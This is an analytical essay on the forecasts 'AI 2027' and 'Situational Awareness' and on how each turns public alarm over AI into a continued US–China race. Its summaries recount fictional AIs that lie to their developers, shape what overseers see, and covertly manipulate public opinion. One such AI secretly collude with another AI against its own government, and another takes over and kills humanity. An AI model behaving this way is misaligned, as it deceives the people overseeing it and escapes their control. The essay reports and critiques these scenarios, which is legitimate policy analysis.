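# How AI scenario forecasts turn public alarm into a US–China race

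## What are AI scenario forecasts, and what is the crisis-then-race pattern?

A scenario forecast is a detailed story, with dates, of how its writers think events could plausibly unfold. Two especially well-known forecasts about advanced AI are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Both describe a few years in which companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, and soon afterwards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at all of it.

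Partway through each story, something frightening about the AI is discovered, and officials or the public become alarmed. Yet work on AI continues or speeds up because China is close behind. This is the crisis-then-race pattern, and it matters to anyone who hopes that a serious scare, short of catastrophe, would lead governments to restrain AI.

### Forecasts in the form of a story

Most AI forecasts predict numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, compares the median predictions from a survey with the actual scores on five tests related to AI research. Each prediction in such a survey is separate, and a predicted test score doesn't indicate what the president would do on learning of it. A scenario combines many such predictions into one sequence of events, including political ones.

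A policy proposal argues for a course of action, whereas *AI 2027* describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and aims for predictive accuracy. The organisation behind it, the AI Futures Project, published its advice separately in the summer of 2026, in proposals for American regulation and in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is about reaching an international agreement. Aschenbrenner separates forecast from advice less clearly. In his chapter *IV. The Project*, he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also argues that a government-led AGI effort is the only sane option.

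AI scenario forecasts are closer to novels. *AI 2027* has invented companies (OpenBrain leads in America, DeepCent in China), and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. But unlike a novel, *AI 2027* comes with separate forecasts of computing power, security, timelines and the goals that AI systems might acquire, so readers can dispute its reasoning as well as its plot.

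Some planners write scenarios without claiming to predict anything. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), the think tank CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether America's lead over China is under a year, measured as the time China would need to reach America's present level of capability. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team threw out combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. This gives policymakers a range of futures to prepare for, whereas *AI 2027* offers one path that forks near the end.

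### Who wrote them, and how

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time the essays came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios noted this in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) and warned readers that the 165 pages relied on "lots of speculation and projection". He wrote for outsiders. He thought only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming, and when he announced the series, he complained that virtually nobody else was taking it into account. He lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip".

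Aschenbrenner forecasts the technology by extending trend lines. The computing power used for training roughly triples each year, and algorithmic efficiency improves at about the same rate, so together they produce about a tenfold gain every year. He adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks, and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He has no trend line for politics and reasons instead from precedent, chiefly the sudden American response to Covid in March 2020 and the Manhattan Project. He expects a government AGI effort, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028.

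*AI 2027* is the work of a team. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021 and founded the AI Futures Project after leaving the company in 2024. Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competition record, and Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on the computing and security forecasts. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wanted a wide readership, and people find a concrete story more real than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it.

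They wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play governments, companies or AI systems in an unfolding crisis. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work.

The authors wrote the race ending first. In it, OpenBrain continues with a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, and humanity loses control. The authors write that they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and that they added the slowdown branch afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland told AXRP that they also added it because a single ending would have made the team look more confident than it was.

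He also said that the authors tried for some time to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three extra months were too few to solve the alignment problem, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic. The published slowdown therefore depends on some luck. Their failure is weak evidence about the world, since it shows only what one group, starting from its own premises, could make believable. It does show, though, that the group's difficulty was with the politics of buying time.

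### What the year in the title means

The title *AI 2027* has caused confusion because 2027 was the authors' modal year, and their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines the modal year as the single most likely year for a milestone, and the median as the date by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. The median falls after the mode when a forecaster allows for a long tail of late dates. According to the same clarification, Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians, and so overstated how far the authors had pushed back their forecasts.

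Even so, the forecasts had moved later by January 2026, with Kokotajlo's median at the end of 2030 and Lifland's at the start of 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines still.

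The latest update, of 10 November 2026, is a much larger jump. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down by much. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human team and no AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so for the boldest of them the median for this is now 2027 too.

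Not everyone has followed them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's finding is about automating AI research and is no evidence about whether that automation leads to superintelligence. This is a fair objection to how the scenarios end, but it applies much less to their moment of alarm, because in *AI 2027* the alarm comes while AI is taking over research and before superintelligence exists.

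The story marks its stages with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes 1.5 weeks of research progress in one week. METR's estimate covers the overall pace of progress, which depends only partly on better algorithms.

### The five links

The crisis-then-race pattern has five links.

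1. An incident reveals a danger from AI. Usually this is a warning shot, an incident that exposes a serious danger without being an irreversible catastrophe.
2. The public or officials learn of it and take fright.
3. The government responds by taking more control of AI development, and sets no binding limits on it.
4. The people in charge think a rival country is close.
5. They continue.

In AI 2027, researchers find that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them about work that could expose its misalignment. The news leaks and causes an outcry while China is only a few months behind. The scenario's two endings share these events and diverge at the fifth link.

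The two texts differ on what happens to public alarm. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, decision-makers hear the public's fear but mostly set it aside. Astral Codex Ten describes both countries as pursuing full automation "over public objections". In *IV. The Project*, the alarm leads to a great deal of action that serves the race, as when the leading companies merge under government direction. Evidence for the first story would therefore include a government ignoring worried voters, while a government that answers them with emergency powers and a large budget for AI would fit the second, even though it may look responsive.

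A scenario can most easily depart from the pattern at the third link. CFG considered a backlash in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want AI progress shut down completely. Fear on that scale would be a very strong form of the second link, but CFG's team judged that it would push towards restraint, making it more likely that developers stop building larger systems and that countries reach a multilateral safety agreement.

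### What detail costs, and what it buys

A chain is less probable than any of its links. Suppose that each of the five has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held. The probability of the whole chain is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Every step is more likely than not, and the story as a whole fails five times out of six. For the chain to reach even odds, each link would need about 87%. These figures are only an illustration, and neither text gives any like them.

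The calculation needs the condition "given that the ones before it have held" because the links are not independent. If officials are already frightened of China, for example, they may be readier both to take control of the companies and to keep going. To estimate what would follow once the public is frightened, one can treat the first two links as settled, and the remaining three at 70% give 34%. The 17% figure covers only a race that follows from all five links, and countries can also race without a crisis.

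Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. Lifland told AXRP that on the large questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely, but then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving the AI's exact goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If a chain of events has a 17% probability, adding a detail with a 15% probability lowers the total to about 2.5%. This is a problem for readers because such details also make a story convincing.

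Leaving out everything unlikely would not help either, because a story in which nothing unlikely happens is itself improbable. Lifland gives the example of an event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it, although the chance of it happening at least once in two years is slightly better than even.

The argument for detail is that it exposes hidden assumptions. Someone can say that governments would "respond" to a scare without saying how, but a scenario writer has to decide who meets, what they know and how far behind China is. *AI 2027* compares the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan, and it offered prizes for the best rival scenarios to encourage critics to be equally specific. But Lifland said he was disappointed by how little good work had built on the scenario, given the attention it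 received.

Detailed predictions, unlike vague ones, can also be graded afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. This is in slight tension with the November finding that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of schedule, though the two measure different things.

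Checks of these forecasts have so far been most informative about technology. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's check of the dated claims in *Situational Awareness*, rates them as more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the leak, the outcry and the decision to continue all fall in 2027.

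## How does AI 2027 get from a leaked memo to a continued race?

The leak in *AI 2027* comes in October 2027, about a year after the public starts to turn against AI. In late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, many people fear that AI will take their jobs next, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. Nobody in the story responds to the protesters. Around the same time, the Department of Defense quietly starts contracting OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, and this contract affects later events much more than the protest does.

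### The White House chooses the race before the leak

From January 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best model, Agent-2, for its own research. Officially, only about 200 people at the company and 50 government officials know what the model can do. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because, according to AI 2027, the executive branch is basically the only actor that could still stop the company. A footnote rules out Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too out of the loop.

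In February someone in the administration suggests nationalising OpenBrain. The president sides with his tech-industry advisers, who argue that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and only adds security requirements to the defence contract. When China steals Agent-2 soon afterwards, officials become more convinced that they are in an arms race.

The public first sees the new technology in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its next model. Outside evaluators have found that, with some extra training, the model could guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. OpenBrain sells it anyway, since its safeguards hold up well as long as it stays on the company's servers. The product is a huge success, but 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve, a net approval of −35%. By August, net approval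 is falling towards −40%.

In AI 2027, White House officials know that AI is unpopular but believe they will lose catastrophically to China if they stop developing it. They offer the public job training and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and then "focus entirely on winning the arms race". They make plans to take rival companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. China, which has much less computing power and fears losing, sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. All this happens two months before the leak, so the government has already decided to keep racing when the public becomes alarmed.

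Critics have disagreed about whether *AI 2027* predicts too little public opposition or too much. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought it underestimated how unhappy people would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. The AI safety researcher Max Harms doubted that the public would take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and expected AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain. In a blog post answering critics, the *AI 2027* team stood by its prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the country's most important problem. It argued that the most frightening capabilities would be secret and that even widespread worries rarely move that poll. The team told Harms that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would probably get worse as people lost jobs. Both answers can be right, because many people can dislike an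 AI company and still think other issues are more important.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a backlash would slow AI down as it became more important to society. The authors agreed that the effect was real, but in their scenario most of the development happens behind closed doors, and the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, takes only about a year. Leicht had expected this answer and objected that companies must keep selling successful products to justify the enormous investment. The authors think that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for a year. Their plot depends on this, because if OpenBrain had had to release its best models as it developed them, opponents would have had months to organise before October.

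### From the newspaper to the committee

In September OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo arguing that the latest model, Agent-4, may be working against them. They want the company to go back to Agent-3 until they know more. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

Then a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which reports that a secret AI is out of control. The article also says that Agent-4 can help make biological weapons and automate most white-collar jobs. The backlash is massive, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to it. Twenty per cent of Americans now call AI the country's most important problem, five times the 4% that the authors defended to their critics. Allied governments learn that they have only seen obsolete models. European leaders accuse America of "creating rogue AGI"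 and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and alignment researchers, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority.

After this, Congress hardly matters, and neither ending contains a vote on limiting AI. The slowdown ending gives a reason, which is that people can't agree on what they want. Some want AI shut down completely and others want to race faster, while some ask the government to step in and others blame it for the whole problem. This is a better explanation than the footnote about Congress, which accounts for only part of the inaction because legislators who have read about Agent-4 in the newspaper are no longer so far out of the loop. They are still slow compared with Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. But in the slowdown ending Congress passes payments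 for displaced workers, similar to those of the Covid pandemic, so it can act when its members agree.

White House officials are frightened too. They worry that Agent-4 is misaligned, that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and that people are losing their jobs, so they want more control over the company. They amend the defence contract to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside OpenBrain's leaders. Then they tell the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but now has the oversight it needed. They also consider replacing the chief executive, but back down when OpenBrain's employees protest. The employees still have some leverage that the protesters in Washington lacked, since *AI 2027* estimates that OpenBrain's research would have slowed by half without its human staff in June.

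The committee is created by a contract, which needs only the agreement of OpenBrain and the administration. A law would have needed a public debate and a majority in Congress, and it could have set limits for courts to enforce. This contract leaves the limits to the committee's own members, some of whom run OpenBrain while the others work for a government that has committed itself to beating China. AI 2027 says its authors are "not at all confident" about the type of contract and chose one to be concrete. The broader choice of a deal with the administration is less arbitrary, because it follows from their view that only the executive branch could stop the company.

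Many voters and legislators want AI development to stop, but the committee only has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally. The worried researchers tell its members that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if they keep trusting it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and that both options seem extreme and unlikely. In AI 2027's account of the debate, nobody mentions that China asked about a treaty in August and is now using international summits to call for a pause. The chief executive suggests a compromise, with extra safety training and better monitoring, that would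 let work continue at "almost-full-speed".

### One vote, two results

The story forks at this point. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote in both, two switched votes account for the difference.

AI 2027 attributes the committee's vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the two endings share everything up to the vote, so in the race ending the public is just as angry and the committee has heard the same warnings. AI 2027 doesn't explain why these forces sway the committee in only one ending.

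AI 2027's writers developed the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the same point and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. The narrow committee votes suggest they thought such a committee could vote either way, but the margins aren't evidence of how much public pressure it would take to change the result. AI 2027 does give one reason to expect a vote to continue. A footnote reports that, judging by the writers' personal conversations, most people at the leading AI companies don't think they will need to slow down at all.

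### If the committee continues

OpenBrain announces new safety measures and applies some quick fixes, which make the warning signs go away without solving the problem. In November it starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to protect Agent-4's interests. The committee gives Agent-5 more and more autonomy because it has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind.

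In the same month, China's General Secretary offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause, the most serious offer in either ending. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and he understands that America could use advanced AI to bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. Most Americans support going to the bargaining table, but the president nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask why he should stop when America is winning, and the race continues.

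AI 2027 covers this refusal in three short sentences, without specifying what China would concede or how it would prove that it had stopped. It also doesn't explain what became of the president's doubts, although in August he was troubled by the thought that the AI systems might betray him. Agent-5 is probably part of the explanation, since by now it is better at office politics than any group of humans and is shaping the evidence that reaches the committee. But to the extent that Agent-5 influenced the decision, it is a weaker guide to how politicians would treat a frightened public.

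In this ending, decision-makers hear the public's alarm but set it aside, and it later fades. By the end of 2027, most officials with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day. In 2028 it manages the economy so well that people are happy to give up their jobs, and people who still warn about AI are mocked because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. America and China build up their armed forces on the advice of their AI systems, which then arrange a peace treaty that serves neither country. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

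### If the committee slows down

If the vote goes the other way, OpenBrain has more time to investigate Agent-4. The company makes it harder for copies of the model to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and soon has enough evidence to shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but humans can generally follow its reasoning. The public is still dissatisfied and becomes even more hostile to AI.

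The slowdown also uses up OpenBrain's lead, and the president's response takes America back into the race. In November he uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept this without suing, in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. AI 2027 calls this soft nationalisation, meaning that the government directs private companies without formally owning them. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. An enlarged Oversight Committee, which now includes the president, runs the project.

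In the slowdown ending, officials act on the alarm that they set aside in the race ending, but some of what they do furthers the race. They slow AI development for safety, then merge the companies to recover the lost ground. This makes China afraid that America will soon be too far ahead to catch. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses.

In December diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two governments do nothing. AI 2027 presents the main obstacle as political. Neither side wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that technical checks could guarantee the other's honesty, even though their engineers think so. In an appendix the authors are fairly optimistic about such checks. Tamper-resistant devices could report what each chip was doing, and a few hidden data centres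 would matter little at first because AI research needs so much computing power. The governments therefore fail to act almost entirely because of distrust and the fear of losing face.

Two months later the president asks Safer-3, by then better than top human experts at almost everything, for his options. He can do nothing and let China overtake America, race hard enough to crush China at the risk of nuclear war, or seek a compromise that would give each side most of what it wants and allow more time for safety. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". AI 2027 quotes the slogan, Ronald Reagan's summary of his Cold War strategy, from the investor Marc Andreessen. The president reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. AI 2027 doesn't explain why he prefers this gamble to the compromise.

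### The argument about China

The table sets out the main proposals to slow down or make a deal, with DeepCent's position at the time.

| Date | Ending | DeepCent's position | Proposal | American decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Both | Two months behind | China suggests a treaty | No: officials would rather increase America's lead |
| October 2027 | Race | Two months behind | Stop using Agent-4 | Continue: a slowdown would sacrifice the lead |
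| October 2027 | Slowdown | Two months behind | Stop using Agent-4 | Slow down: public pressure and fear of misalignment |
| November 2027 | Race | Three months behind | China offers concessions for a pause | No: America is winning |
| December 2027 | Slowdown | Level | China wants a mutual slowdown | Nothing: neither side wants to be seen giving in |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Slightly behind | Safer-3 lists a compromise | Race: China may not go to war |
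| April 2028 | Slowdown | Close behind | Researchers beg for more time | Continue: America must prevail |

The Americans in AI 2027 slow down in one of seven decisions, and the size of their lead has little to do with whether they do. They treat a two-month lead as too small to risk, but when the lead is three months, stopping seems pointless to them. By this reasoning, they would never have a large enough lead to slow down for safety. Real governments may well argue like this, but if so, China's closeness, which later evidence can test, explains less of the plot than it seems to. The November decision suggests that the characters would find another reason to race if China were a year behind.

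The blogger SE Gyges objects more generally to China's role in the story. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Gyges argues that the arms race is the story's main conflict. Gyges says that because Chinese AI always turns out misaligned and only American AI has a chance of turning out well, worrying about safety becomes the same as wanting America to win. A commenter, S.K., replied that the outcome depends on whether the Americans slow down, since their own AI is also misaligned in the race ending.

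S.K. is right about the fork. AI 2027 also explains why China fails in the slowdown ending. DeepCent suspects its model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it trusts an alignment method that won't take much time. Gyges's objection is stronger for what happens after the vote. From then on, the humans in charge try to fit safety in while staying ahead of China, and the good outcome depends partly on America having the more powerful AI when the bargaining starts. Gyges adds that a company would be delighted to have the government close its competitors and give it their staff and hardware, which makes it easier to believe that OpenBrain would cooperate with the merger.

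### What voters get

In the slowdown ending, the public gets another chance to change the government's course because 2028 is an election year. By March, AI is voters' top concern, and mostly they want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%, clearly better than the previous August, though AI 2027 doesn't explain the improvement. The vice president is running for president and campaigns on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. In April, OpenBrain has a superintelligence. All the candidates promise some combination of beating China and staying safe, and none offers to stop AI development.

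In May OpenBrain releases a smaller version of this superintelligence, Safer-4, with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that the public doesn't know about these instructions. Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses their job.

In July, the two countries' AI systems negotiate a peace treaty. China's model, which is misaligned and has deceived its own government, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the deal to the White House. The two systems also write a public treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. AI 2027 lists public support for a deal among the reasons the governments sign, along with unease about the pace of progress and the AI systems' argument that each side could verify the other's compliance. People in both countries are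 delighted. The vice president, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily in November. In 2030, AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government.

In this ending, public opinion helps produce the vote to slow down, the payments to displaced workers and, eventually, the treaty. It also helps protect the election, since the committee gives both parties equal access to its AI partly because members expect Congress, the courts and the public to object to anything else. But in the nine months between the vote and the treaty, the government builds a superintelligence and a robot army while most voters are hostile to AI. Voters get a deal with China only after two AI systems have designed it and a third has spent two months trying to influence their opinions.

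The opposition candidate asks for Congress to control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, and this mostly satisfies the public. In an appendix, the authors accept that the arrangement can't last. They consider it plausible that if the committee splits, its members will share power with Congress and later with the public, but also plausible that they will use the AI to end democracy.

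### How firmly the authors hold to the plot

The computer scientist Wei Dai questioned the slowdown ending, asking why Agent-4 would let the committee act against it once it realised that the researchers had caught it. Kokotajlo, the lead author, called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at corporate politics, and that the committee might decide out of its sight. He added that anyone who still thought Agent-4 could talk its way out could treat this as an objection to the slowdown ending, since the race ending already shows an AI winning people over.

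The authors built *AI 2027* from likely events, so it may also leave out some ways the public could win. In a rival scenario, a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay AI into the next decade. The authors replied that this could happen. If a crash, a war and public unrest each had a 30% chance, their story would include none of them, even though at least one would probably occur. So the story's lack of unrest doesn't mean they predict there won't be any.

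*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, drops the assumption of a single dominant company and gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind. If a committee that governed only OpenBrain slowed it down, another American company would catch up within weeks. Officials would presumably need to control all three companies before a vote like the one in October could gain much time.

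Kokotajlo has also described the government in the original story as "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists", a remark S.K. quotes in reply to Gyges. This fits the text, in which tech leaders advise the president against nationalisation and OpenBrain's leaders talk him out of a treaty. The forecast is therefore more conditional than it looks, because a president with other advisers might have accepted China's offer in November. The authors endorse the vote to slow down but do not endorse many of the choices that follow it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Larsen and his colleagues called for a "verified slowdown" by America and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. In *AI 2027*, the diplomats consider something similar in December 2027, but their governments turn it down.

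## How does Situational Awareness turn alarm into a government project?

In *AI 2027*, the White House takes more control of OpenBrain after a newspaper report frightens the public. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to intervene in a similar way without a public outcry. In *IV. The Project*, officials ignore AI for years, then become alarmed by what it can do and start a national effort to build superintelligence before China does.

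### How Washington wakes up

Aschenbrenner expected the first big shocks in 2025 or 2026, when AI would beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and earn the big technology companies over $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start to automate software engineering and other office work. At each step, more scientists, executives and officials would conclude that AGI was close.

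Situational Awareness predicts "the first genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI, such as systems that help novices make biological weapons or hack critical systems on their own. It also expects America to discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated its leading AI companies, and says this is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger for a government project. It predicts that around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington will turn sombre, and people at the Pentagon and in congressional briefings will ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

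The Project starts between late 2026 and 2028. The leading companies agree to merge more or less voluntarily, much as they made commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The researchers may not have to work for the government, since Aschenbrenner thinks the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared it to Operation Warp Speed, in which the government paid companies in advance for Covid vaccines. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions, though his forecast runs to 2028.

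Aschenbrenner's two examples of frightening demonstrations would show that AI is powerful, but not that its developers can't control it. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* warns that Agent-4 may be working against its own company, and an obvious response is to stop using it. If an AI can help anyone make a weapon, the obvious worry is who else will get it, and a worried government may well want to own the AI, guard it and build a better one. Aschenbrenner allows that the demonstration could be "something else entirely", and elsewhere he writes at length about losing control of superintelligence. But in his story Washington acts mostly out of fear of a weapon, which makes the decision to build The Project seem more natural than it might after a scare about misalignment.

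### The Covid analogy

Aschenbrenner expects society to neglect AI for a long time, then respond late, crudely and on an enormous scale. One of his two historical analogies is the spring of 2020. In late February he thought Covid was clearly about to sweep the country, but the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. A few weeks later the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had foreseen the epidemic but not how strongly society would react.

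Governments acted on Covid in March 2020 because hospitals were filling up, markets were crashing and deaths were rising every day. Almost everyone was at risk, and a week's delay made things visibly worse. The US Senate passed the main relief bill 96 to 0. AI could cause a similar emergency, for example if someone used it to shut down a country's hospitals. But most of the signs on Aschenbrenner's timeline are commercial successes. He suggests that $10 trillion companies will make people take AI seriously, just as the stock-market collapse made many take Covid seriously. A boom gets people's attention, but it rarely persuades them that they need emergency measures. In *AI 2027*, White House officials use the booming stock market to reassure the public.

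The analogy's bigger weakness is that the main response to Covid was to stop things. Governments closed schools, shops and borders at huge cost, and Warp Speed came later. A president who followed this example with AI might shut down the data centres. So Covid is good evidence that a government can change course within weeks, but not that a frightened government would speed up AI. Aschenbrenner needs China to make that case, because closing American data centres might help a rival country, which closing New York's theatres did not.

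### The atomic bomb analogy

The other analogy is the slow start of the Manhattan Project. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but it did little. Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December. As Aschenbrenner tells it in *IV. The Project*, the government acted once most scientists believed that a bomb was within reach.

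Scientific agreement mattered, but so did the war. Britain was already fighting Germany, and physicists feared a German bomb. Roosevelt backed a larger American effort in October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor put the country at war and made it much easier to spend money without explaining why. America isn't at war with China. Aschenbrenner thinks a formidable Chinese AGI effort would create enough urgency by itself, but neither of his analogies tests this, because one involves a world war and the other has no enemy.

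Nuclear weapons and AI also differ as technologies. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, which states could control. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals it can copy it without limit. This makes guarding the weights more important, but also less likely to work for long. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, raises the possibility that AGI might be "intelligence on tap", which thousands of industries combine with their own tools to make products. A government could then keep its military uses of AGI secret without controlling the companies that supply it, as it does with most military technology.

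The security chapter of *Situational Awareness* tells another story about the atomic bomb. In the autumn of 1940, Fermi found that graphite could probably be used in a reactor, and Szilard talked him out of publishing the result. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly. Without Fermi's figures to correct the mistake, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The story shows, as he intends, how much secrecy can matter. But Szilard and Fermi kept this secret themselves, more than a year before the full-scale government project existed, so the example supports better security at AI companies at least as well as it supports a government takeover.

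### An alarm without a public

The two precedents, Covid and the atomic bomb, involve different people. In 2020 the whole country could see the danger, and politicians acted in public. The bomb project was a secret among scientists and officials, and Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president didn't know about it. His AI story has the scale and suddenness of the Covid response, but the people who become alarmed are insiders, as in the bomb project. He describes them as "leading scientists and executives and government officials". In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he writes that for the next few years the fate of the world rests on the few hundred people who understand what is coming.

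*Situational Awareness* hardly mentions the general public. Automation is one of the signs that make insiders take AGI seriously, but Aschenbrenner doesn't consider that people who lose their jobs might vote against developing it. Unlike in *AI 2027*, the government doesn't have to override a public that wants AI to stop. The only people who are afraid already think in terms of national security, so their fear turns into support for The Project from the start.

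Patel said that AI would raise people's energy bills, automate their jobs and make climate change worse while helping Big Tech, and that this didn't sound like a situation in which a president would speed up AI development to make sure America won. Aschenbrenner replied that it would depend on how much people were "feeling it". He then talked about the world wars, when governments borrowed more than 60% of GDP, and about the Thirty Years' War, and said that the American national security establishment thinks very seriously about competition with China. All this may be true, but Aschenbrenner was talking about officials, and Patel's question was about voters. The wars are also a doubtful comparison, because most people in those countries knew who their enemy was.

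The cost of The Project makes it harder to ignore that Aschenbrenner's story leaves out voters. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts at about $100 billion today. A wartime government could hide that much from most of Congress. Even one trillion dollars is ten times as much, and Aschenbrenner accepts that Congress would have to be involved. Its members would then have to defend the spending to voters.

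### Why he rejects regulation

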